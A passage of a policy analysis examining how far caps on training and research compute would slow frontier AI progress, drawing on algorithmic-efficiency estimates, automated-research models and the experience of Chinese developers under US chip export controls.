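The formula gives sensible results at both extremes of b. If b is very large, new ideas are almost impossible to find, so the developer needs the same total FLOP as before but spends it at a tenth of the speed, and progress is ten times slower. If b is close to zero, ideas barely get harder to find, and progress slows only as much as research does, by a factor of k^a. The AI Futures estimate has the same two limits. The formula leaves out the period just after the cut, when progress slows by the full factor of ten before partly recovering.

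The AI Futures group surveyed AI researchers and concluded that ten times more experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times more productive, which corresponds to a ≈ 0.4. A sixfold slowdown then requires b ≈ 1.7, while the slowdown is fivefold if b = 1 and fourfold if b = 0.5. The Whitfill model's growth rates imply a stronger effect of experiments (a ≈ 0.79 if b = 1) and a 7.8-fold slowdown. All of these slowdowns are inside the 80% interval, but the two models use the same law of research, so an error in that law could affect both.

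In the formula, cutting training compute matters more than cutting experiments. With a = 0.4 and b = 1.7, a tenfold cut to training compute alone slows progress by a factor of 4.3, while the same cut to experiments alone slows it by a factor of 1.4. The two effects multiply to give the sixfold slowdown. By this estimate, an agreement that limits only training could still slow progress considerably, but it would have to limit all the training a company does in a year. A cap on single runs would let the company keep improving its best model in a series of smaller runs. The estimate also treats AI development as one continuous training run. In practice, developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, so a cut would slow progress more than the formula predicts.

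The delay also depends on when the limit starts. In one run of the same simulation, AI can take over a developer's coding in 2030 if nothing changes. Stopping growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays this to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it only to 2031, because by then the developers already have most of the chips they need.

### Is compute really the bottleneck?

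In both models, improving algorithms depends almost entirely on experiments. Another view is that clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments by designing them better or learning more from small ones. If so, a compute limit would slow progress less, and AI systems that do research could make the limit less effective.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They estimated staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. One can estimate the elasticity of substitution from how the companies responded. This is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to staff when their relative price changes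 by 1%. Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one, in which case a shortage of either holds back the other.

The two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. The first counted raw compute and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute. The second counted experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, because the largest runs kept growing. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

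Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how most companies divided their compute, so they assumed that research always used a third as much as training. This nearly amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The ratio is also disputed. In the appendix to their time-horizon paper, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of total R&D compute.

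Under the second version, a cap on single runs, unlike a freeze on all R&D compute, would loosen the bottleneck that was supposed to make it effective, so more than 44% of the pace might remain. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest run. A cap stops the largest run from growing, so the same research budget buys more full-scale experiments each year than it would without the cap.

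### Could AI researchers do without more chips?

If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, better software would mean more or better automated researchers, who would then improve the software again. According to Forethought, a research organisation, how far this would go depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to further research, and the distance to the physical limits of software efficiency. A number called r measures the returns. Progress accelerates if r is above one, because the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and slows if r is below one.

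Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. With the average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, with no additional chips. Under these assumptions, freezing R&D compute would not prevent a rapid acceleration.

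There are good reasons to doubt that r would be so high under an agreement. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below one. Chan and colleagues also note that the estimates come from years when compute grew very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. If compute for experiments carries a third of the weight in research, as in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix on staff, the average r of 1.39 becomes 0.67 × 1.39 = 0.93, just below the threshold for acceleration. This calculation mixes estimates from different settings, so it shows little more than that r could plausibly be on either side of the threshold.

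AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10^13 tokens a day. If a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens, that would match the work of about 20 million researchers, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. A tenfold cut in compute would leave the equivalent of two million, still hundreds of times more than any frontier company employs. Few realistic limits would leave a developer short of AI labour, so a limit would have to slow progress by constraining experiments.

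Theory doesn't settle whether limiting compute would slow AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks from humans, but leaves a full account of compute's other roles, including experiments, to future work. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone can't keep AI progress accelerating, though they might if researchers can extrapolate from small experiments.

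Evidence from inside the companies is starting to appear, though most of it is hard to check. In November, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that is right, research labour must matter a good deal, because AI labour alone could not double the pace if progress depended only on experiments. But outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from additional compute.

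Results on other tests are less impressive. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Humans pay roughly $2,500 for each further 1%, so the models offered better value only on budgets of $3,300 or less. Newer models may do better, and the training was already highly optimised, but the results are far from full automation.

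### The faster trend of 2026

If AI speeds up its own development, the time horizon should grow faster than compute alone would predict, and it has. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, while Whitfill and colleagues based their model on a doubling time of seven months. Chan and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about three months since 2024.

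The effect of a cap depends on why progress accelerated. Suppose first that training compute still grew fivefold a year and γ stayed at 0.454. For the time horizon to double every 131 days, algorithms would have had to improve about 14-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. A cap on single runs would then slow progress to 62% of that pace, and the time horizon would double every seven months. That was the average pace from 2019 to 2025, which few people at the time considered slow.

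Another possibility is that γ rose. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, and METR's older tasks were mostly of this kind. If developers found a more effective way to turn compute into success on such tasks, the share that remains under a cap is still 44% and the time horizon would double about every ten months. This explanation seems to fit the most recent period better, because algorithms would have to improve about 90-fold a year to explain a three-month doubling on their own, far above the top of the interval that Whitfill and colleagues give. Part of the gain would also be temporary, because developers can't keep raising reinforcement learning's share of compute indefinitely.

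Some of the acceleration may come from measurement problems. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and one of its researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy", as Lee reported. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20%. By May its hardest tasks were too easy, and it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results in November from a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Exponential growth continued on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America, but models remained weaker where the work required judgement.

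AI systems seem to be improving more slowly at real research than on the benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's figures on tasks its own staff gave to AI systems. Between June and October 2026, the time horizon at 80% reliability on those tasks grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, but these tasks are more relevant than self-contained puzzles for estimating how an agreement would affect AI research. The results suggest that human judgement still limits how much extra AI labour can achieve.

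The faster trend also makes the published delays look too long. If one month means 167 working hours, a model with a twelve-hour horizon in February 2026 needs just under four doublings to reach a one-month horizon. At 131 days per doubling, it would get there in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's old spending plan starts. The four-year delay for one-month tasks would disappear, although later milestones would still be delayed. Similarly, a treaty that took effect in 2028 would be too late to delay one-month tasks but would still delay later milestones.

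Better data could narrow these ranges considerably. Chan and colleagues want governments to make AI companies report how they divide their R&D spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Economists could then estimate how much labour can replace compute instead of assuming a figure, and negotiators would have better evidence for choosing what to limit.

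## How fast would better algorithms wear a compute cap away?

As algorithms improve, a model that would exceed a fixed compute cap today will eventually fit under it. How soon depends mostly on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls, and the main estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose a capability takes F FLOP to train today and the requirement shrinks by a factor of a every year. After t years, developers need F / a^t. Setting this equal to a cap of K FLOP gives the time until the capability fits under the cap:

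t = ln(F/K) / ln(a)

For example, F could be 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, and K could be 10^24, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Developers would then need a hundredfold improvement. The table also covers a milder case, in which the cap is 10^27 FLOP and F is roughly 4.5 × 10^27, which is probably what the largest runs use now.

| Required compute falls each year by a factor of | 10^26 capability fits under a 10^24 cap after | 4.5 × 10^27 capability fits under a 10^27 cap after |
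|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 16 months |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 8 months |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 7 months |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 4 months |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the cap, making the cap ten times lower adds only 2.1 years at the slowest rate in the table and less than seven months at the fastest.

### Where the rates come from

The historical threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and its amount of training data, D. To account for better methods, it gives both more weight over time, so a model from year t performs as if it had N × e^(pt) parameters and D × e^(qt) data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss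 shrinks by a factor of e^(p+q) a year. The estimated factor is about three, so the compute requirement halves roughly every eight months.

This estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, now calls that assumption clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he acknowledges a calculation by Parker Whitfill in which true growth could be up to nine times slower.

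The sixfold estimate uses newer models and a broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year. They then assumed:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures the return to compute and b the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k within model families, much as Whitfill and colleagues did for time horizons, and it averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

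The range for this estimate runs from 1 to 50, largely because k is estimated from only twelve Llama models. The first two generations suggest that requirements fall fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 suggests twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the Llama 3.1 figure is so much higher. Still, the central figures roughly agree with the earlier calculation that 44% of progress would continue under a cap on single runs. On the capability scale, algorithms account for 0.297 of the 0.55 units gained each year, or 54%.

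Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the proposal for a 10^24 cap at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got much higher estimates with a simpler method. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. At each score level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

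The lines for individual levels fall anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and this wide range casts doubt on the method. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute to train. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less about a week later, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. When a critic objected, Scher dropped Grok 3 and another very large model. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic still considered the method unreliable but made a similar forecast, a drop of about 13-fold over the next year at one score level.

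The 2026 estimates mostly reinterpret the same evidence. Ho now guesses that algorithms improve about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The hundredfold improvement would take two years at the tenfold rate, and between 14 months and more than six and a half years across the interval. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February, lists three lower estimates, all between threefold and fourfold, including a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Cautious negotiators should probably plan for tenfold, because a cap designed around threefold would last less than half as long as expected if the true rate were tenfold.

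### Catching up with a known capability

Scher's figures measure how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached. Reaching it first takes more compute. Once a strong model exists, developers can use it to write training data for smaller models or train them to imitate it, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the language model BERT's ability with 3% of the compute. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and they can often read about some of the leader's methods. Compute estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so they overstate how much the methods themselves have improved.

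Governments can't undo the training that came before a cap, so developers could use their existing models to teach smaller ones that comply. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 20-fold a year, a new model as good as Grok 4 would fit under a 10^24 FLOP cap in about two years. But distillation mostly helps a small model approach its teacher. For abilities that no model has yet, developers would have to rely on progress at the frontier, so the cap should erode more slowly once the new models match the old ones. Erosion would speed up again if a country outside the agreement, or a party in breach of it, trained a better teacher.

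Some of the saving in training compute also reappears as a higher cost of running the model, which a cap on training does not count. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the older Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. Scher found the new model more expensive to run despite its smaller size, because it reasons at length before it answers.

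### Would progress continue at the same rate?

All these rates come from years when training runs were growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that this growth may explain much of the measured progress, because the most important improvements save more compute in larger runs.

They first removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test added another factor of less than 10. By contrast, the 2024 estimate by Ho's team implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

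To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues compared models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of an older network called an LSTM to reach a modest loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss, which takes larger models. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

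If they are right, holding training compute constant would remove one of the main sources of measured progress. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, ten years of research brought only about a 20-fold gain, or 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold improvement would take 15 years. This is an extreme case. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow a hundred million times more compute, so new methods that need scale could still show much of their benefit.

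The evidence for this view is thin. The experiments used less than about 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for large models are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out post-training and don't test the effect of better data. Ho thinks better data may explain more of the recent progress than better algorithms do, and he points out that AI models improved over the past year even though training compute grew little.

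A more direct test is to compare models from different years that used about the same training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI reports that this comparison implies progress of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI may have trained the newer model partly on a larger model's outputs, so some of this progress may be catch-up to that larger model. Still, the comparison suggests that progress at constant compute is well above zero and well below sixtyfold a year.

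### What past innovations cost to develop

A low enough cap could also stop researchers from running the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this against past innovations. Barnett, who is also at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from their earlier models. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The transformer, for example, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

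Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP. Most of these nine are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a full model, although some needed many chips at once. Barnett found that about half of the 36 would have been possible if a researcher's total compute had been limited to the amount used to train GPT-2, on the order of 10^21 FLOP. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

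The caps that governments are likely to consider would have made even less difference. The innovation on the list that used the most compute, a way of training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have blocked none of the innovations, even if it had applied to each project's total compute. Two-thirds of them took less than 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week, though a few of these needed the equivalent of hundreds of H100s for a short time.

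Newer innovations took much more compute to develop. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the FLOP per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Cheaper chips explain only part of this, since computing per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a GPT-2-sized compute budget would have ruled them out. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that year will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps near those levels might slow research by then.

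The projection estimates how much compute researchers would use without a limit, which may be far more than they need. With less compute, they could run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. The projection may also be too low, because the study covers only published successes, and developers also spend compute on ideas that fail and on checking that a promising method still works in a large model. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep many of their methods secret, and post-training may follow a different pattern.

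Barnett also gives every innovation the same weight. Gundlach and colleagues consider the transformer and the 2022 research on balancing model size with data the two most valuable changes. The first took 4 × 10^19 FLOP and the second about 10^23, so a 10^24 cap would have allowed researchers to develop both. But with much less compute than that, they might not have noticed how valuable the transformer was, since its advantage over the LSTM is fairly small in small models.

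### A cap that falls every year

Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve. If they divided it each year by a, the factor by which algorithms had improved, the best permitted model would stay about equally capable. Companies could keep replacing their models at a lower training cost, so they would keep the capabilities they already had but lose future gains.

Nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve each year. To offset threefold annual gains, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, and to offset tenfold gains, it would have to fall to 10^19. A schedule agreed in advance could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 400. If the cap fell too slowly, developers could still reach dangerous abilities. If it fell too fast, the best models they could train would get worse every year. Gundlach and colleagues' results make it more likely that a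 schedule would cut too fast, because efficiency gains may be smaller under a low cap than at the frontier.

Adjusting the cap based on monitored training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, would be better than following a fixed schedule. But inspectors would have to see developers' best methods, which companies and governments want to keep secret. The parties could also dispute each adjustment.

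Better algorithms would also make violations harder to detect. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that falling compute requirements would eventually let small, unmonitored clusters train dangerous models. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^23, about ten weeks' work for 16 H100s, after three years of tenfold improvement a year or a little over six years of threefold improvement a year. Lowering the legal limit wouldn't help much then unless inspectors also tracked clusters of fewer than 16 chips, many of them in universities and small companies. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, compute limits would no longer work at all.

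### Restricting research

The other option is to slow algorithmic improvement. If restrictions on research reduced it from tenfold to threefold a year, the hundredfold improvement would take 4.2 years instead of two. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and the treaty he drafted with Scher combines a cap with a ban on capability research. Both work for an institute that wants a halt, but the arithmetic supports their argument if progress under a cap stays close to tenfold a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the cap alone would slow progress considerably, and a ban would add less.

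A ban would have drawbacks, because much of the research it would cover makes every kind of AI cheaper. FlashAttention, for instance, speeds up a standard step in a transformer without changing the result, so it is as useful to a developer of medical software as to one pursuing superintelligence. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks. They would also affect academic science, since seven of the 36 innovations he examined came from universities.

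Deciding what to ban would be difficult. Inspectors who monitor compute would probably miss research that needs almost none, like a quarter of the innovations on Barnett's list. If better data drives much of the progress, officials would also have to regulate the companies that collect and write it, a large industry in which Surge AI alone had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. A ban in only the United States and China would miss some research, because six of the innovations came entirely from Britain, Germany, Canada and Singapore.

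Barnett sees one advantage in the treaty's plan to interview and track researchers. Few people can advance the frontier, so others would notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments may also refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors, and then even a government that obeyed the ban couldn't prove it. AI systems that can do research would make monitoring harder still, since inspectors could learn little from interviews and travel records about what software is doing in a data centre.

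Governments can't make researchers forget a method that is already public, so a ban can at most preserve the level of efficiency that exists when it begins. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, delaying the ban by two years would weaken the cap as much as raising it a hundredfold.

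## What do developers do when compute is scarce?

Chinese AI companies are the closest real example of developers working under a compute limit, because the United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. Their best models are only months behind the American ones, and much of their published research is about getting more out of each chip. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because Chinese developers kept getting chips and could also learn from American models.

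### What the United States has restricted

The October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the limits, such as the H800, an H100 with slower connections to other chips. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules to cover those chips too. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*, the 2023 rules also reached the Middle East and overseas companies with headquarters in China. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describe guidance from May 2026 confirming that the licence requirement applies to Chinese-owned firms abroad.

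Renting chips was easier. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Data centres in Singapore and elsewhere could buy the chips without a licence, and Chinese companies could rent them remotely to train models.

Washington then loosened the limits on direct sales too. In January 2026, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), it began to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, which are powerful but no longer the best available. By May it had approved about 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips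 to Chinese firms*. Far fewer seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

Part of the reason is that Beijing also limits imports, to reduce China's dependence on American technology. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. For this chip, at least, the Chinese government was enforcing a tighter limit than the American government.

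A Commerce Department rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies "significant" computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. TechCrunch put this at about 750 H100s, a figure repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run and more than 50 years to repeat Grok 4's. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for useful experiments at a data centre supplied without a licence, but not enough for a frontier run.

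The rule counts linked data centres as one and can apply to installed chips if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, and chip factories such as TSMC's face stricter checks when they make advanced chips for Chinese designers.

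A week after announcing the rule, the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other firms, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Licensed sales have also stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, and Jensen Huang returned as chief executive six days later, so the halt may not last.

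The effects on research will take time to appear. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips. But the Chinese models that anyone can test today were developed when companies could still rent chips abroad.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with the United States. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, but OpenAI also publishes some, and some Chinese models are closed.

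Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the lag at three months. The lag is longer on some individual tests, including one of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, where it is about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

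The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' skill at cyberattacks. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap on these tests was wider, at six to ten months, through most of 2025.

The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers can't have seen. If that held for Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. However, the private tests sometimes run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the results.

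Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how uneven the gap can be. Its release in July 2026 made investors doubt how long the American lead would last, but when AISI and its American counterpart tested it together, it was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if imitation passes on common skills more easily than the hardest ones.

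A lag in months indicates relative pace only when tracked over time. If Chinese developers improved at a fraction s of the American pace, their lag would grow by 1 − s years every year. At half the pace, their lag would have grown by two years since October 2022. None of the measured lags is close to two years, so the controls can't have caused a large and lasting slowdown relative to the United States unless something else made up for it, as several things may have.

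### What Chinese developers changed

DeepSeek has described its methods in more detail than most frontier companies, and its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 is the best record of how a developer economises on compute. The model is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many smaller networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which the usual rule of thumb converts to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much. In 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, which uses an even smaller share of its parameters at a time, 32 billion of a trillion by the company's own account.

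DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This roughly doubles a chip's speed and reduces the data it has to move, but rounding errors can spoil training. DeepSeek first compared the two formats on smaller models and found that the loss differed by less than 0.25%.

DeepSeek's clearest response to the export controls was the way it managed communication between chips when training V3. It used 2,048 H800s, whose connections Nvidia had slowed to meet the American limits. Its engineers had the chips exchange data while calculating and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. A company with unrestricted H100s would have had much less reason to do this.

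DeepSeek's whole training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The dollar figure became famous, but as DeepSeek said at the time, it leaves out the earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek then turned to reinforcement learning. Its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1 describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that started from V3's base model and learned only by attempting problems and receiving rewards, with no worked examples first. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. In a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that R1's additional training cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of training V3. The share had grown by December 2025, when DeepSeek reported spending more than a tenth as much on V3.2's post-training as on its pre-training.

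Both companies also publish their models' weights, probably more for the commercial benefits of openness than because chips are scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that openness attracts talented people and earns respect. Alibaba also publishes many models, though it has far more chips than DeepSeek. Scarcity might still encourage publishing, because a company that can't serve many customers itself can let others run the model on their own hardware.

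Scarcity doesn't fully explain the technical choices either. Google researchers were building large mixture-of-experts models years before the export controls, and OpenAI used the same design for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI also released a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before DeepSeek did. American companies also have reason to cut costs. The controls probably made Chinese developers adopt these methods sooner and push them further, but most of the methods would have spread anyway.

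Efficiency has not fully made up for the missing compute. In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek says the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP, and the company plans to use more compute for pre-training. The model also needs longer answers than Google's Gemini 3 Pro to reach the same quality.

### Leaks in the limit

The controls did not create a larger gap partly because Chinese companies had more chips than the rules would suggest. Some bought early. A 2024 paper by DeepSeek's engineers describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s that DeepSeek's parent company began building in 2021, before any restrictions.

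Others rented chips. Moonshot was short of compute by American standards but could still get a substantial amount this way. It has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a large part of the capacity behind its Kimi models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If each chip were as fast as an H100, together they could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak, an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4's training compute.

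Smuggling is harder to measure. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of technology to China. In July Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring Blackwell chips illegally, though it is unclear how many the US government thinks Moonshot has. Nvidia's Huang has long said there is no evidence of smuggling. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that the gap in the rental rules allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips to go to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

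Chinese chips fill some of the remaining gap. Bessent takes the low number of H200 orders as a sign that China is trying to build its own chips, but he thinks it is "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times), a view he has an interest in promoting. Chinese analysts are not much more optimistic about the most demanding work. Analysts cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, expect tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing somewhat, while demand for affordable AI services speeds up the move to domestic chips.

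Learning from the leaders may matter as much as any of this. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling American models without permission. Followers learn from published research too, so a short lag partly reflects how fast knowledge spreads. Tao relays a CNBC report that tighter chip controls and efforts to prevent distillation could together widen the gap between the two countries through 2027. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

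### A cap by consent is a different kind of limit

Export controls limit one country's hardware, so they constrain everything its developers do, including running experiments and serving customers. A cap on training runs would not restrict those activities, but it would also apply to the leading developers. Chinese developers under export controls have always had stronger American models to learn from, but there would be no stronger models to copy if every leading developer stopped at the same cap. The fact that Chinese developers lag by only a few months is therefore weak evidence of how fast the frontier would advance under a cap.

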